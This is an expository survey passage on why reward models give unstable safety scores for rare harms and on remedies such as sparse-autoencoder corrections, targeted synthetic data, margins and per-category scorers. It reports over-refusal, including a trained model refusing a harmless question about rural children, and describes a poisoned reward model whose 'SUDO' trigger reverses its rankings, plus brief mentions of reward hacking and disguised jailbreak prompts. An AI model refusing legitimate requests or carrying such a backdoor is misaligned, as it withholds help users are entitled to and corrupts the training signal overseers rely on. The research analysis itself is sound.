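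Poisoned-Reward-7B failed in a different way. Earlier researchers had corrupted 10% of its training examples so that the word "SUDO" in a prompt would reverse its preferences. Adding the word flipped 92.5% of its correct rankings. Its accuracy on ordinary pairs was the highest of the four models, so the problem was not visible in that test.

#### A repair inside the reward model

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* also proposes a way to correct the scores without retraining the reward model. The method uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts the reward model's internal activity into a long list of features (here 16,384), only a few of which are active at a time. Flipped pairs activated an unusual set of features. For the Llama-based Skywork model, a classifier that used these features told flipped paraphrases from ordinary pairs 94.6% of the time, while a classifier that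 used the raw activity was right 50.9% of the time, about chance.

One version of the repair learns a small correction from the features and adds it to the score. On the same reward model, it restored the right order in 81.3% of the pairs flipped by added sentences but only 20.5% of those flipped by paraphrasing. Added sentences leave an obvious trace, whereas a paraphrase changes many words slightly. When the added sentences weren't in its training data, the correction restored 68.7% of pairs. When Claude wrote the paraphrases instead of GPT-4o, it restored 17.8%, and the classifier's accuracy fell to 72.5%.

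When trained on paraphrases, the correction also reversed 6.2% of the correct rankings on untouched pairs. Leaving aside pairs that the reward model ranked wrongly from the start, it would break more rankings than it fixed if flipped paraphrases made up less than about 23% of the pairs a developer cares about. That makes it hard to recommend for paraphrasing, though it looks more useful against known phrases.

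A second version suppresses the 200 features that rewording activates most. When tuned on paraphrased harmlessness pairs, it barely changed the Qwen-based model's safety score on RewardBench 2 (from 92.0% to 93.1%) but cut the model's mathematics score from 73.2% to 37.2%.

### Testing ordinary changes in wording

In *Reward Auditor*, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested 26 reward models on RM-Bench, a public benchmark covering chat, mathematics, code and safety. They applied ten kinds of change, none of them optimised to flip a ranking. Five affected the prompt: quotation marks for emphasis, odd spacing around punctuation, an irrelevant username, an irrelevant web link and typing errors. The other five affected the responses: synonyms, greater length, Markdown formatting, translation, and translation combined with formatting.

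Their method measures changes in the reward model's confidence, which is the Bradley–Terry probability that the better response wins. If a typo in the self-harm prompt narrows the gap between A and B from 2 points to 1, the confidence falls from 88% to 73%. The model still scores A higher, so its accuracy would not change, but a further disturbance could now more easily put B first.

For each pair $i$, let $\Delta_i$ be the confidence before the change minus the confidence after it. The effect size is the average drop divided by the standard deviation of the drops:

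$$\hat{e} = \frac{\text{mean}(\Delta)}{\text{std}(\Delta)}$$

A positive value means that confidence fell on average. To check whether a drop could be due to chance, Zang and colleagues use a permutation test. If a change has no systematic effect, a 10-point fall on a given pair is as likely as a 10-point rise. The test therefore flips the signs of the $\Delta_i$ at random many times and recalculates a test statistic each time. If $c$ of $B$ random versions give a statistic at least as large as the observed one, the p-value is $(c+1)/(B+1)$.

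Testing 26 models with ten changes takes 260 tests for each part of the benchmark. With the usual 5% cutoff, about 13 would look significant even if no change had any effect. The method adjusts its cutoffs to limit the proportion of these false alarms.

On the chat part, 22 of the 26 models lost significant confidence under at least one change. Synonyms and translation caused the most widespread losses. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, whose rankings often flipped in the ETH Zürich experiment, had an effect size of 0.449 for synonyms and 0.549 for translation. Even an irrelevant web link had an effect of 0.255, while longer responses and Markdown formatting raised its confidence. So this model is sensitive to synonyms even without a search for the most damaging words, although an effect size doesn't measure how many rankings changed.

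RM-Bench divides safety into two parts, one with requests that a model should answer and one with requests that it should refuse. Confidence was much less stable on both than on mathematics and code. A reward model called FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, for example, held up well on code but poorly on safety. (Banerjee and colleagues used this model as a stand-in for the true reward when they evaluated some of their trained policies.)

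Zang and colleagues attribute the difference to subjectivity, since people can check a calculation more easily than they can judge a refusal. Label sparsity could also contribute, but it probably isn't the whole explanation, because chat was about as unstable as safety and general preference datasets usually contain a lot of chat. The study didn't compare how many labels each reward model had for each subject, so it can't separate the two explanations.

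They also checked whether unstable scores affect the policy. They picked five reward models with low risk and five with high risk on the chat part, then used each to train two policies, one on ordinary prompts and responses and one on altered versions. They used GPT-5 to compare the two policies from each reward model. The higher the reward model's risk, the worse the policy trained on altered versions did, with a rank correlation of −0.881. This is strong evidence, but it is limited to general chat and to ten reward models chosen from the two extremes. A later section takes up the separate question of whether a reward model's test results predict how safely a trained policy behaves.

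### Changing the source of the responses

Scores can also become less reliable as the policy's responses grow less like the labelled ones. Eisenstein and colleagues measured this on the Reddit summaries. Every 2,000 steps of reinforcement learning, they sampled five responses to each prompt and compared how pairs of their reward models ranked them. Training reduced agreement, especially when the KL penalty was weak. Reward models from different pretraining runs agreed even less.

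This is the closest any of the five studies comes to showing an effect of scarcity. The reward models had plenty of labels for the kinds of response in their training data but none for the new kinds that the policy learned to produce. However, the experiment didn't test whether the reward models would agree again if some of the new responses were labeled and the models were retrained.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs*, studied why chat models often become less safe after further training on harmless material, such as medical questions or programming exercises. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rewrite the answers in these datasets as itemised Markdown with the same meaning. They compared scores for the original and rewritten answers, and trained models on one version or the other. They measured safety by how often harmful requests succeeded, including requests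 disguised by adversarial techniques.

The format made a large difference. Disguised harmful requests succeeded against Llama-3 36.7% of the time before any further training, 95.8% after training on the original medical answers, and 70.3% after training on the rewritten ones. Most other combinations of model and dataset also ended up safer with the rewritten answers. One exception was Qwen2 trained on programming answers, where harmful requests without a disguise succeeded 3.2% of the time after training on the original answers and 5.7% after training on the rewritten ones.

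Li and colleagues then scored both versions with five open reward models. The reward models often gave the rewritten answers lower scores, even though training on those answers usually led to safer models. Li and colleagues conclude that reward models are unreliable guides to safety.

The result shows that scores can change when another model rewrites an answer. The rewriting also changed the format, so the result can't isolate the effect of the source. The reward models and their training data stayed fixed, so it also doesn't show how a scarcity of safety labels affects scores. It is also weak evidence that the reward models misjudged safety. An explanation of how to treat a sprained ankle is equally safe as a paragraph or as a list, so a lower score for the list may reflect its perceived quality. The safety benefit appeared only after a model had trained on thousands of such answers, and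 a reward model that scores one answer at a time can't detect that benefit.

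## Adding data and richer labels for rare harms

More and better data is the most direct remedy, although none of those studies added safety labels for a rare harm to see whether the scores became steadier. The argument is that a Bradley–Terry reward model learns whatever the labels determine, so unstable scores are a fault in the labels. In the earlier example of 100 self-harm pairs, no change to the network can reveal which of the safer responses' shared features makes them safe. A few pairs that separate those features could reveal it, as could labels that record why one response is safer or by how much.

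This approach also leaves the rest of training unchanged. The developer still has one reward model that gives each response one score, and can use the same PPO or GRPO code.

### Finding what a dataset lacks

A developer can count the labels in each harm category, but the count doesn't reveal whether 500 self-harm labels cover 500 situations or one situation 500 times. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Less is Enough*, measure variety inside a language model instead. They use a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that the ETH Zürich project used to correct reward scores. It converts the model's internal activity $x$ at each word into features $z$, then reconstructs the activity from them as $\hat{x}$. The standard training loss is

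$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises using many features at once. Li and colleagues instead enforce sparsity directly, allowing only 20 of 65,536 features to be active at a time. Because so few features are active for each word, many of them respond to one recognisable subject. One feature in their autoencoder responds to questions about robbing banks and houses, and another to requests for help with cheating in exams.

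The procedure for filling gaps has four steps:

1. GPT-4o mini reads the ten passages that activate a feature most strongly, describes what they have in common and rates the feature's relevance to the task. Two human annotators both agreed with its choices for 84% of the toxicity features they checked.
2. The developer runs a reference dataset and the existing training data through the autoencoder. A relevant feature counts as missing if at least one reference example activates it and no training example does.
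3. For each missing feature, a language model writes several examples from the description. The autoencoder identifies one that activates the feature strongly and one that activates it weakly.
4. The language model receives these two examples as a demonstration and writes more. The developer keeps only those that activate the feature above a threshold.

For the robbery feature, the language model wrote a question about what to steal from a rich neighbour's house without getting caught. Li and colleagues measure success by coverage:

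$$\text{coverage}=\frac{\text{relevant features active in the generated data}}{\text{relevant features active in the reference data}}$$

For toxicity, coverage was 69.6% when the language model worked from descriptions alone and 81.8% when it also saw the demonstrations.

### What the generated examples achieved

Li and colleagues tested the method on several tasks, two of which bear on safety. In the first, they trained a classifier to recognise toxic user queries, added 200 generated examples to its training data, and tested it on 2,853 real queries, of which 7.33% were toxic. They measured the area under the precision–recall curve, on which random guessing would score about 7. In the second, they trained a Bradley–Terry reward model on human helpfulness preferences plus 300 generated examples and tested it on RewardBench.

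They ran each experiment in two ways. One trained only the final layer, and the other also trained small matrices added throughout the model (a technique called LoRA). The figures after ± are standard deviations.

| Test | Baseline | Generated data, final layer only | Generated data, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic queries (area under curve) | 38.97 ± 2.74 | 49.12 ± 0.49 | 62.60 ± 4.41 |
| RewardBench safety (accuracy) | 51.89 ± 8.96 | 74.32 ± 0.36 | 75.63 ± 1.18 |
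| RewardBench chat (accuracy) | 67.04 ± 3.02 | 82.68 ± 0.00 | 94.41 ± 0.48 |
| RewardBench reasoning (accuracy) | 67.68 | 72.46 ± 0.78 | 62.60 ± 3.28 |

The 300 examples raised safety accuracy by more than 20 points and reduced its spread from about 9 points to about 1, so a developer who retrained the model could expect a similar safety accuracy each time. Scores for individual responses may still vary. Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models were almost equally accurate but often chose different responses.

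The toxicity result is harder to interpret because the paper gives the same baseline, down to the standard deviation, for both kinds of training. That baseline probably comes from only one of them. If it comes from training the final layer alone, the like-for-like gain on toxic queries is about 10 points rather than 24. The gain in safety accuracy is large in either case.

It is less clear why safety accuracy improved. The reward model learned from helpfulness pairs, and the reference data used to find its missing features also came from helpfulness examples, so the experiment didn't fill gaps in a set of safety labels. Other ways of generating the same number of examples also helped. The best of these, which asks a language model to reason before it writes new tasks, reached 70.34% safety accuracy. Most of the improvement over the baseline therefore doesn't depend on finding missing features,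 although targeting those features added about five points.

Li and colleagues provide better evidence for targeting with an experiment that varied how many of the missing features they covered. With the final layer trained, average RewardBench accuracy rose from 68.64% when they covered 30% of the features to 74.76% when they covered all of them. On toxic queries, writing more examples for the same features helped much less than covering more features. This fits the earlier argument that a few labels of a new kind can help more than hundreds of familiar ones.

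*Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) applied a similar method to safety, but trained the policy directly, without a reward model. The team started with harmful and harmless prompts from the public dataset WildJailbreak and looked for safety-relevant features that those prompts didn't activate. For each of these features, a language model wrote a plain request and then disguised versions of it, similar to those people use to get around a model's safety training. The same model then wrote refusals to the harmful requests and normal answers to the harmless ones. The team kept only the prompts that activated the intended feature.

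| Safety examples used | Harmful requests that succeeded | Harmless requests refused | Overall safety accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 real | 22.0% | 34.5% | 71.75% |
| 4,000 real, 4,000 generated without targets | 20.0% | 36.0% | 72.00% |
| 4,000 real, 4,000 generated for target features | 24.0% | 20.5% | 77.75% |
| 120,000 real | 21.0% | 21.5% | 78.75% |

With 8,000 examples, half of them targeted, the policy scored within a point of one trained on 120,000 real examples. It also scored higher than one trained on 8,000 real examples, but only because it refused fewer harmless requests. Harmful requests succeeded slightly more often. The results therefore support using targeted data to distinguish harmful from harmless requests more precisely, but not to catch more harm.

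The team doesn't report how much results vary between training runs. Every percentage in the two middle columns is a multiple of 0.5, which would fit a test with 200 prompts of each kind. At that size, a 2-point difference could easily be due to chance. A 14-point difference would be hard to explain by the choice of prompts, though it could still reflect variation between training runs. With 40,000 real examples, the policy refused 43.0% of harmless requests, more than with either 8,000 or 120,000, so the refusal rate doesn't fall steadily as data increase.

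### Whether generated examples can replace real ones

*Less is Enough* counts a feature as missing from the training data only if some reference example activates it, so it cannot detect gaps that the reference data shares. If neither dataset contains a certain kind of fraud, for example, coverage can be 100% even though the reward model has not been trained on it. *Qwen-Scope* avoids this restriction by considering every feature that a judge model rates as relevant to safety, whether or not any example activates it. This works only if the autoencoder has learned the feature and the judge model rates it as relevant.

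An example can also activate a feature without being difficult or correctly labelled. A language model asked to write about self-harm may produce a safe response that gives a crisis line and an unsafe one that openly encourages self-harm. A reward model can separate these easily, so it learns almost nothing from the pair. A response that mixes a crisis line with tips for concealing self-harm would be far more useful, but the procedure doesn't favour such responses, because the autoencoder would detect self-harm in the easy and difficult cases alike.

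Some evidence counters the worry that generated examples are too easy. The toxicity test used queries from real users, so the classifier's improvement wasn't limited to machine-written text. The disguised prompts in *Qwen-Scope* also address part of the problem. But neither study reports results for each harm category, so a developer can't tell whether performance improved on the rarest harms.

Generated data can also repeat the errors of the model that wrote it. If a language model fails to classify advice on extreme fasting as dangerous to someone with an eating disorder, it may label that advice safe in every example it writes. More examples from the same model would reinforce the mistake. The choice of generator matters in some cases. Li and colleagues scored 49.12 on toxic queries with examples from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 44.90 with examples from GPT-4o mini. The Qwen Team used GPT-4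 and GPT-3.5 to write its examples, then repeated the experiment with Gemini-3-Flash and got similar results. The similar results make it less likely that a quirk of one model explains the findings, but different language models can share a mistake. Real labels for the harm in question are the only reliable check, and even a few dozen would help if developers kept them out of training.

### Recording how much safer a response is

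Another way to get more information is to enrich the labels that a dataset already has. Meta's annotators did this by hand when they rated how strongly they preferred a response. Feng, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *LEGEND*, automated the task. They add a margin $m$ to the Bradley–Terry loss, so that for a safer response $y_c$ and a less safe response $y_r$ it becomes

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)-m\big)$$

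If Response A to the self-harm prompt scores 2 points above Response B, adding a margin of 1 raises the loss from 0.13 to 0.31 and more than doubles the gradient that pushes the two scores apart.

To calculate the margins, Feng and colleagues took harmful questions from AdvBench, a set of about 500 harmful instructions. They paired each question with a harmful answer from a language model without safety training and with a harmless answer from a template such as "I cannot answer that". They then recorded the language model's internal representation $h$ at the last word of each answer and averaged the differences:

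$$v=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[h(x_i,y_i^{\text{safe}})-h(x_i,y_i^{\text{harmful}})\big]$$

Dividing $v$ by its length gives a direction $u$ that should run from harmful to safe. For each pair in the preference dataset, the raw margin is the distance between the two responses along that direction:

$$\mu=\big[h(x,y_c)-h(x,y_r)\big]^\top u$$

Small differences in $\mu$ are unreliable, so Feng and colleagues sorted the pairs into ten equal groups. The group with the smallest distances received a margin of 0.1, the next 0.2, and so on up to 1.

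*LEGEND* tested its margins with four reward models on two safety datasets, each with roughly 10,000 training pairs. Average accuracy rose by 2.05 points on one dataset and 2.34 on the other. Margins calculated from the average score gaps of three additional reward models worked about as well, with no statistically significant difference. However, *LEGEND* needed 21 to 23 minutes of computing on each dataset, while the three-model method needed 72 to 276.

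These gains are modest, and they depend on the language model that supplies the direction. When Feng and colleagues replaced the 7-billion-parameter model with a 13-billion-parameter one, the average gain on the Safe RLHF data disappeared, and two of the four reward models did worse than with no margins. The larger model's margins clustered more tightly, and Feng and colleagues suspect that it separates harmful from harmless responses less well.

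The harmless answers in the templates used to find the direction were all refusals, so the direction may partly measure how much a response resembles a refusal. Response A declines to help with concealment but also asks about the user's safety. A curt "I cannot answer that" might be further along the direction than Response A, although it is a worse reply to someone who is hurting themselves. The experiments provide slight evidence of this problem, since the reward model sometimes picked harmless responses unrelated to the question when selecting the best of 32 or 64.

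The margins also can't supply knowledge about a rare harm if the language model's representation lacks it. They refine the labels on existing pairs but don't add new pairs, even for a category that has only 20.

### Training on preferences and ratings together

Ratings of several qualities give more information than a single margin. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, trained one network on preference pairs and on responses rated for qualities such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. The network turns a prompt and response into an embedding $f(x,y)$. One output layer, with weights $w$, converts the embedding into a preference score. Another, with weights $V$, predicts the list of ratings $a$. Training minimises the sum of two losses, each averaged over its own dataset:

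$$-\log\sigma\big(w^\top[f(x,y_c)-f(x,y_r)]\big)\;+\;\big\lVert V^\top f(x',y')-a\big\rVert_2^2$$

The first term is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. The second is the squared error in the predicted ratings. The rated response $y'$ doesn't have to appear in any preference pair. Unlike a single preference label, a single rating sets a definite target. Because both terms train the same embedding, the ratings influence the preference score even if the developer never uses the predicted ratings.

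Zhang and colleagues tested this on Gemma-2B-it. With 40,000 preference pairs and about 20,000 rated responses, their model's accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench was 81.1%, compared with 66.2% for an ordinary reward model. With 400,000 pairs and 240,000 rated responses, the accuracies were 78.8% and 73.8%. The larger gain on the smaller dataset suggests that ratings help most when preferences are scarce, but it may instead reflect the quality of the ratings, since people wrote them in the smaller experiment and GPT wrote them in the larger one. The figures for the ordinary reward models come from an earlier paper and are given without any measure of variation between runs.

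In the same comparison, a reward model trained with a margin on the 40,000 pairs had a safety accuracy of 56.8%, more than nine points below the ordinary model. On 400,000 pairs, the margin made almost no difference. Those margins weren't specific to safety, so the result doesn't contradict *LEGEND*, but adding a margin can reduce safety accuracy when the dataset is small.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that, with enough data, joint training has a lower expected error than training either output alone. The proof assumes that the ratings, taken together, don't conflict with the preferences. This is plausible for ordinary questions, where people tend to prefer correct and helpful answers, but less plausible for harmful requests. An annotator who rates Response B for helpfulness might give it a high mark because the concealment tips would work, and the embedding would then learn from conflicting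 signals. Ratings of severity within each harm category would fit the assumption better, but developers lack those labels.

Joint training did seem to make the reward model harder to exploit. Zhang and colleagues used reward models to select the best of up to 405 responses, then scored the chosen responses with a larger reference model. With an ordinary reward model, these scores fell as the number of candidates grew, but with the jointly trained model they kept rising. The reference model measured general preference, so this shows resistance to reward hacking in general but not whether the chosen responses were safer.

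### Learning fewer weights from the same labels

A developer who can't get more labels can reduce how much the reward model has to learn from them. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SparseRM*, leave the language model unchanged and train only a small network on top of it. They use an existing sparse autoencoder to find 128 features that are active more often in preferred responses and 128 that are active more often in rejected ones. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the language model's internal representation. Measuring a response along all of these directions gives 256 numbers, and the small network turns them into a score $s$. Its loss is

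$$\max\big(0,\;\gamma-(s_c-s_r)\big)$$

where $s_c$ and $s_r$ are the scores of the preferred and rejected responses, and $\gamma$ is the margin that training demands. Once the gap reaches $\gamma$ the loss is zero, so a single pair can't keep pushing its scores further apart, as it can under the Bradley–Terry loss.

With Gemma-2-9B-it as the language model, *SparseRM* trains about 130,000 weights, while the four reward models Liu and colleagues compared it with train between 39 million and 108 million. All of them were trained on only 1,000 labelled examples. On PKU-SafeRLHF, *SparseRM* was more accurate than most of the others and about as accurate as the best. So a developer with very few safety labels probably doesn't need to train a whole language model as a scorer.

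However, the method for choosing features puts rare harms at a disadvantage. Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 training examples concern self-harm. A feature that appears in every safer self-harm response and nowhere else is active in 2% of preferred responses and no rejected ones, a difference of 2 percentage points. A feature that is active in 30% of preferred and 20% of rejected responses across all harms has a difference of 10 points, so it ranks far higher. The self-harm feature may therefore fall outside the top 128, and the small network would then have no chance to learn from it. Liu and colleagues report overall accuracy, which would hardly change if this happened. A developer could select some features separately within each harm category, though selection from only 20 examples would also be unreliable.

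### Removing doubtful pairs

The last option is to delete labels that are probably wrong. One way to find them is to train a reward model and compare its scores for the two responses in each pair. If the rejected response scores much higher than the preferred one, the annotator may have made a mistake. Keeping only pairs in which the preferred response scores much higher should leave fewer errors, since annotators seldom misorder responses that differ widely. But the reward model already ranks those pairs correctly, so training on them improves it little. For a rare harm, the scores used to filter the pairs are also the unstable scores that the developer is trying to fix.

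Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, look at why a response scores well or badly instead of relying on the gap. They train a reward model on about 102,000 pairs from two safety datasets, then train a sparse autoencoder on its internal activity. From the features whose activity differs most between preferred and rejected responses, they keep 32 that GPT-4o gives the top rating for relevance to safety. Let $\Phi(y)$ be the total activity of the features linked to safe behaviour in response $y$, minus the total for those linked to unsafe behaviour. A pair's safety score is then

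$$\frac{\Phi(y_c)}{T_c}-\frac{\Phi(y_r)}{T_r}$$

where $T_c$ and $T_r$ are the lengths of the two responses. A high score means that the preferred response shows more signs of safety per word. Shi and colleagues remove a small share of pairs with the lowest scores and train a new reward model on the rest.

They report that this improved accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench, where their two original reward models already scored 92.30% and 94.86%, leaving little room for improvement. These models also had plenty of safety data, so the experiment doesn't show whether deleting pairs is worthwhile when labels are scarce. In a category with only 100 pairs, deleting one possibly mislabeled pair also removes 1% of the data.

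Deleting low-scoring pairs could also remove a larger share of the examples of rare harms. Shi and colleagues choose the 32 features by their activity across the whole dataset, so possibly none of them responds to what makes a self-harm reply safe. A correctly labelled self-harm pair would then score close to zero, and if most other pairs score well above zero, it would be among the first deleted. Deleting the lowest-scoring 1% would remove about 1,000 pairs, enough to include every example of a small category. Ranking the pairs within each harm category would prevent this, and people could relabel the lowest-scoring pairs instead of discarding them.

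## Scoring each harm category separately

Deleting the lowest-ranked pairs in a whole dataset can remove the examples of rare harms, because the common harms determine what counts as a low rank. A reward model with one score can fail on rare harms for a similar reason. In the earlier example with 9,900 fraud pairs and 100 self-harm pairs, the best single weight got every self-harm pair wrong. A second model trained only on the 100 self-harm pairs would have learned that more detail is safer in those cases.

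This is the main argument for per-category models. A per-category model is a reward model, or an output head of one, that scores a single harm category. If fraud and self-harm have different scorers, fraud labels can't outvote self-harm labels. The developer can see which scorer is failing, give each category its own threshold, and retrain one scorer without disturbing the others. The balance between categories also becomes a rule that people can read and dispute, such as an average or a minimum. With a single score, that balance depends on whatever mix of labels the dataset happens to contain. (Cat-DPO, which a later section covers, applies the per-category idea without a reward model.)

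### A reward model for each of seven harms

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Reward Scaling for LLM Alignment* (Cheng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) presents DR-IRL, a system of this kind. Its seven categories are crime, physical harm, mental health, insults, unfair treatment of groups, violations of privacy or property, and breaches of ethics. The researchers took 1,000 harmful instructions per category from two existing datasets, so every category has the same number of examples, however rare the harm is elsewhere. A language model then wrote a refusal to each instruction, after reasoning in steps of at most five words each.

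These examples are demonstrations, meaning single good responses with nothing to compare them to. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from demonstrations. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for the behaviour that earns the most of it, whereas the inverse problem starts with good behaviour and looks for a reward that would produce it. DR-IRL chooses the reward model's parameters $\theta$ to maximise

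$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of demonstrations and $\pi_\theta$ is the policy that would result from training on the reward $r_\theta$ with a KL penalty of weight $\beta$. A reward is good, on this definition, if a policy trained on it would be likely to write the demonstrations. An equivalent form is easier to compute:

$$\max_\theta\,\min_\pi\;\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{r_\theta(x,y)-r_\theta(x,\tilde y)}{\beta}+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\right]$$

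Here $\tilde y$ is a response that the current policy $\pi$ generates for the same prompt. Training alternates between two steps. The first raises the score of the demonstration and lowers the score of the policy's response. The second moves the policy towards responses that now score well. As the policy's responses become more like the demonstrations, the two score changes increasingly cancel, and the reward becomes stable.

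The policy's own response thus serves as the rejected half of a preference pair, and nobody has to label it. But this assumes that the demonstration is always the better response. Suppose the demonstration for the self-harm prompt is a short refusal, and the policy writes Response A, which also offers support. Training would lower the score of Response A.

The published samples suggest this concern is real. In one, the language model refuses to respond to the statement that rural children aren't as smart as city children, citing a "language barrier" and saying the question is off-topic. Cheng and colleagues prompted the model to explain its refusals, which is why many demonstrations give reasons for refusing rather than a helpful reply.

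#### Adjusting the reward for difficulty

After training the seven reward models, Cheng and colleagues used them in GRPO, choosing which one scores the responses by the prompt's category. They also multiplied each advantage by a coefficient that depends on the prompt, $\alpha=\alpha^D\alpha^M$.

The first factor, $\alpha^D$, measures how far the policy's response is from the demonstration. A language model splits both texts into short statements, and a text encoder finds the closest match in the response for each statement in the demonstration. If the average similarity of these matches is $W$, the distance is $\delta = 1-W$, and

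$$\alpha^D=\frac{\sigma(\delta)}{\sigma(\bar\delta)}$$

where $\bar\delta$ is the average distance in the category. The second factor, $\alpha^M$, uses the gap between the reward model's scores for the demonstration and the policy's response. It is the logistic function of the category's average gap after removing outliers, divided by the logistic function of the average gap with them.

Cheng and colleagues describe a large $\alpha^D$ as a sign of an easy prompt in one passage and of a hard one in another. Under the formula, $\alpha^D$ is large when the policy is far from the demonstration. Its effect also looks small. If similarities lie between 0 and 1, $\alpha^D$ must lie between 0.68 and 1.46, and a prompt with twice the average distance (0.6 against 0.3) gets a factor of only 1.12. The second factor should usually be close to 1 as well, because it compares two nearly identical averages.

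### Which part of DR-IRL produced the gains

Cheng and colleagues compared DR-IRL with eight baselines on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2-7B. These included the models without further training, fine-tuning on reference answers, direct training on preferences, ordinary GRPO, and STAIR, an earlier method that rewards safety-aware reasoning steps. The table gives results on two of the four safety tests. StrongReject uses harmful requests disguised by two adversarial methods and has a top score of 1. The WildChat column shows the percentage of highly toxic real prompts that the policy refused.

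| Method | StrongReject, Llama | StrongReject, Qwen | WildChat, Llama | WildChat, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.405 | 0.381 | 47.9% | 47.5% |
| STAIR | 0.880 | 0.849 | 69.9% | 80.6% |
| GRPO | 0.811 | 0.516 | 55.6% | 56.1% |
| Seven reward models, no scaling | 0.892 | 0.596 | 67.5% | 72.0% |
| One reward model, with scaling | 0.918 | not reported | 71.5% | not reported |
| Seven reward models, with scaling | 0.936 | 0.880 | 74.2% | 81.5% |

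Full DR-IRL did best in all four columns, though its lead over STAIR was much smaller than its lead over GRPO. Only the last two rows isolate the effect of splitting the reward model. On Llama, using seven reward models instead of one raised the StrongReject score by 1.8 points (on a 100-point scale) and the WildChat score by 2.7. Full DR-IRL led GRPO by 12.6 and 18.6 points on these benchmarks, so the split accounts for about a seventh of that lead. Splitting the model also increased computing time from about 100 to 120 GPU hours.

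The split seems to matter more on a test about stereotypes, where the policy refused 98.9% of the prompts with seven reward models, 96.3% with one, and 96.9% with plain GRPO. But the 2.6-point difference between seven models and one is probably only two or three answers, because most of the published scores on this test correspond to whole numbers of questions out of 95.

The difference between GRPO and seven reward models without scaling is larger, at 8 points on StrongReject for both models, but it reflects three changes. The GRPO baseline used STAIR's training data and an ordinary reward, while the new version used the balanced dataset, learned from demonstrations and split the reward model by category. The experiment doesn't show how much each change contributed.

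On Qwen, most of the improvement came from difficulty scaling, which added 28 points on StrongReject. This scaling doesn't require per-category models. When Cheng and colleagues added it to PPO and to direct preference training, Llama's StrongReject scores rose by about 8 points in each case. It is hard to see how scaling factors so close to 1 could add 28 points. Results may vary a lot between seeds, and the tables don't report that variation.

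The safety tests also reward refusal, so a policy that refused everything would score almost perfectly, and every demonstration in the training data is a refusal. DR-IRL's policies do still answer questions, since Llama's accuracy on school mathematics was 88.1% with DR-IRL, compared with 82.4% with GRPO. But the main comparison doesn't measure over-refusal, such as refusing harmless questions that sound dangerous.

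The seven reward models ranked the curated refusal above a language model's reply in 91.1% of pairs, and accuracy was between 89% and 93% in every category. Two general reward models did worse in all seven categories. But the seven models were trained on the same kind of pairs, and Cheng and colleagues don't say whether the 1,000 test prompts in each category were separate from the 1,000 training prompts.

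Choosing the scorer by prompt can also miss harms from other categories. A reply to someone who is hurting themselves could handle the self-harm well but also recommend a dangerous drug. Only the mental health model would score that reply, and its training data may not include any similar drug recommendations.

### Weighting each scorer by the spread of its ratings

A developer can avoid this problem by scoring every response in every category, but then needs a rule for combining the scores. *ENCORE* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a weighted average, with weights that depend on how spread out each scorer's ratings are.

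They started with ten safety rules, covering matters such as privacy, hate speech, intellectual property and cybercrime. Llama-3-70B-Instruct rated both responses in about 70,000 preference pairs from 0 to 1 on each rule. For rule $k$, let $p_k(s)$ be the share of responses that received the rating $s$. The entropy of the rule's ratings is

$$H_k=-\sum_s p_k(s)\ln p_k(s)$$

It is zero if every response gets the same rating, and highest if all ratings are equally common. Li and colleagues found that rules with higher entropy picked the response that people preferred less often. Across the ten rules the correlation was −0.93. It was −0.89 in a second test with 20 rules and a smaller rating model. They explain this by saying that a rule with evenly spread ratings resembles random guessing. The weight of each rule is

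$$w_k=\frac{e^{-H_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-H_j/\tau}}$$

with $\tau$ set to 2. A very large $\tau$ makes all the weights equal, and a very small one gives nearly all the weight to the rule with the lowest entropy. Li and colleagues trained a network with ten output heads, one for each rule, to predict the ratings, and used the weighted sum as the final score.

They tested it on the safety part of RewardBench. The table shows overall accuracy and two of the five components. Do-Not-Answer contains requests a model should refuse, and the XSTest column covers harmless requests that sound harmful. All four reward models started from the same 8-billion-parameter model.

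| Reward model | Do-Not-Answer | XSTest, should respond | All safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score, Bradley–Terry | 80.8% | 60.0% | 82.7% |
| Ten heads, equal weights | 79.4% | 70.4% | 85.5% |
| Ten heads, weights from a trained network | 77.2% | 73.6% | 86.0% |
| Ten heads, entropy weights | 91.9% | 72.4% | 88.5% |

Ten heads with equal weights beat the single score by 2.8 points, and the improvement came from harmless requests, so separate scores may reduce over-refusal. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separate scores, because the single-score model was trained on human preferences and the ten heads on ratings from a much larger language model.

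Entropy weights added another 3 points, mostly on Do-Not-Answer. With a second starting model, Li and colleagues report 83.1% with entropy weights, compared with 77.7% with equal weights. That result is doubtful because its five component scores are identical to those of a different experiment with an overall accuracy of 87.3%, and the same scores can't have two different averages.

#### The theoretical argument

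Li and colleagues argue that training the weights directly would also give high-entropy rules almost no weight. If the weights are adjusted to minimise the Bradley–Terry loss $L$, the gradient for rule $k$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_k}=\sum_i D_i\big[\psi_k(A_i)-\psi_k(B_i)\big]$$

where $\psi_k$ is the rating under rule $k$, and $D_i$ is the slope of the loss for pair $i$, which always lies between −1 and 1. If a rule's ratings have nothing to do with which response is better, the differences in brackets are positive about as often as they are negative. The terms then cancel, and a weight that starts near zero stays there.

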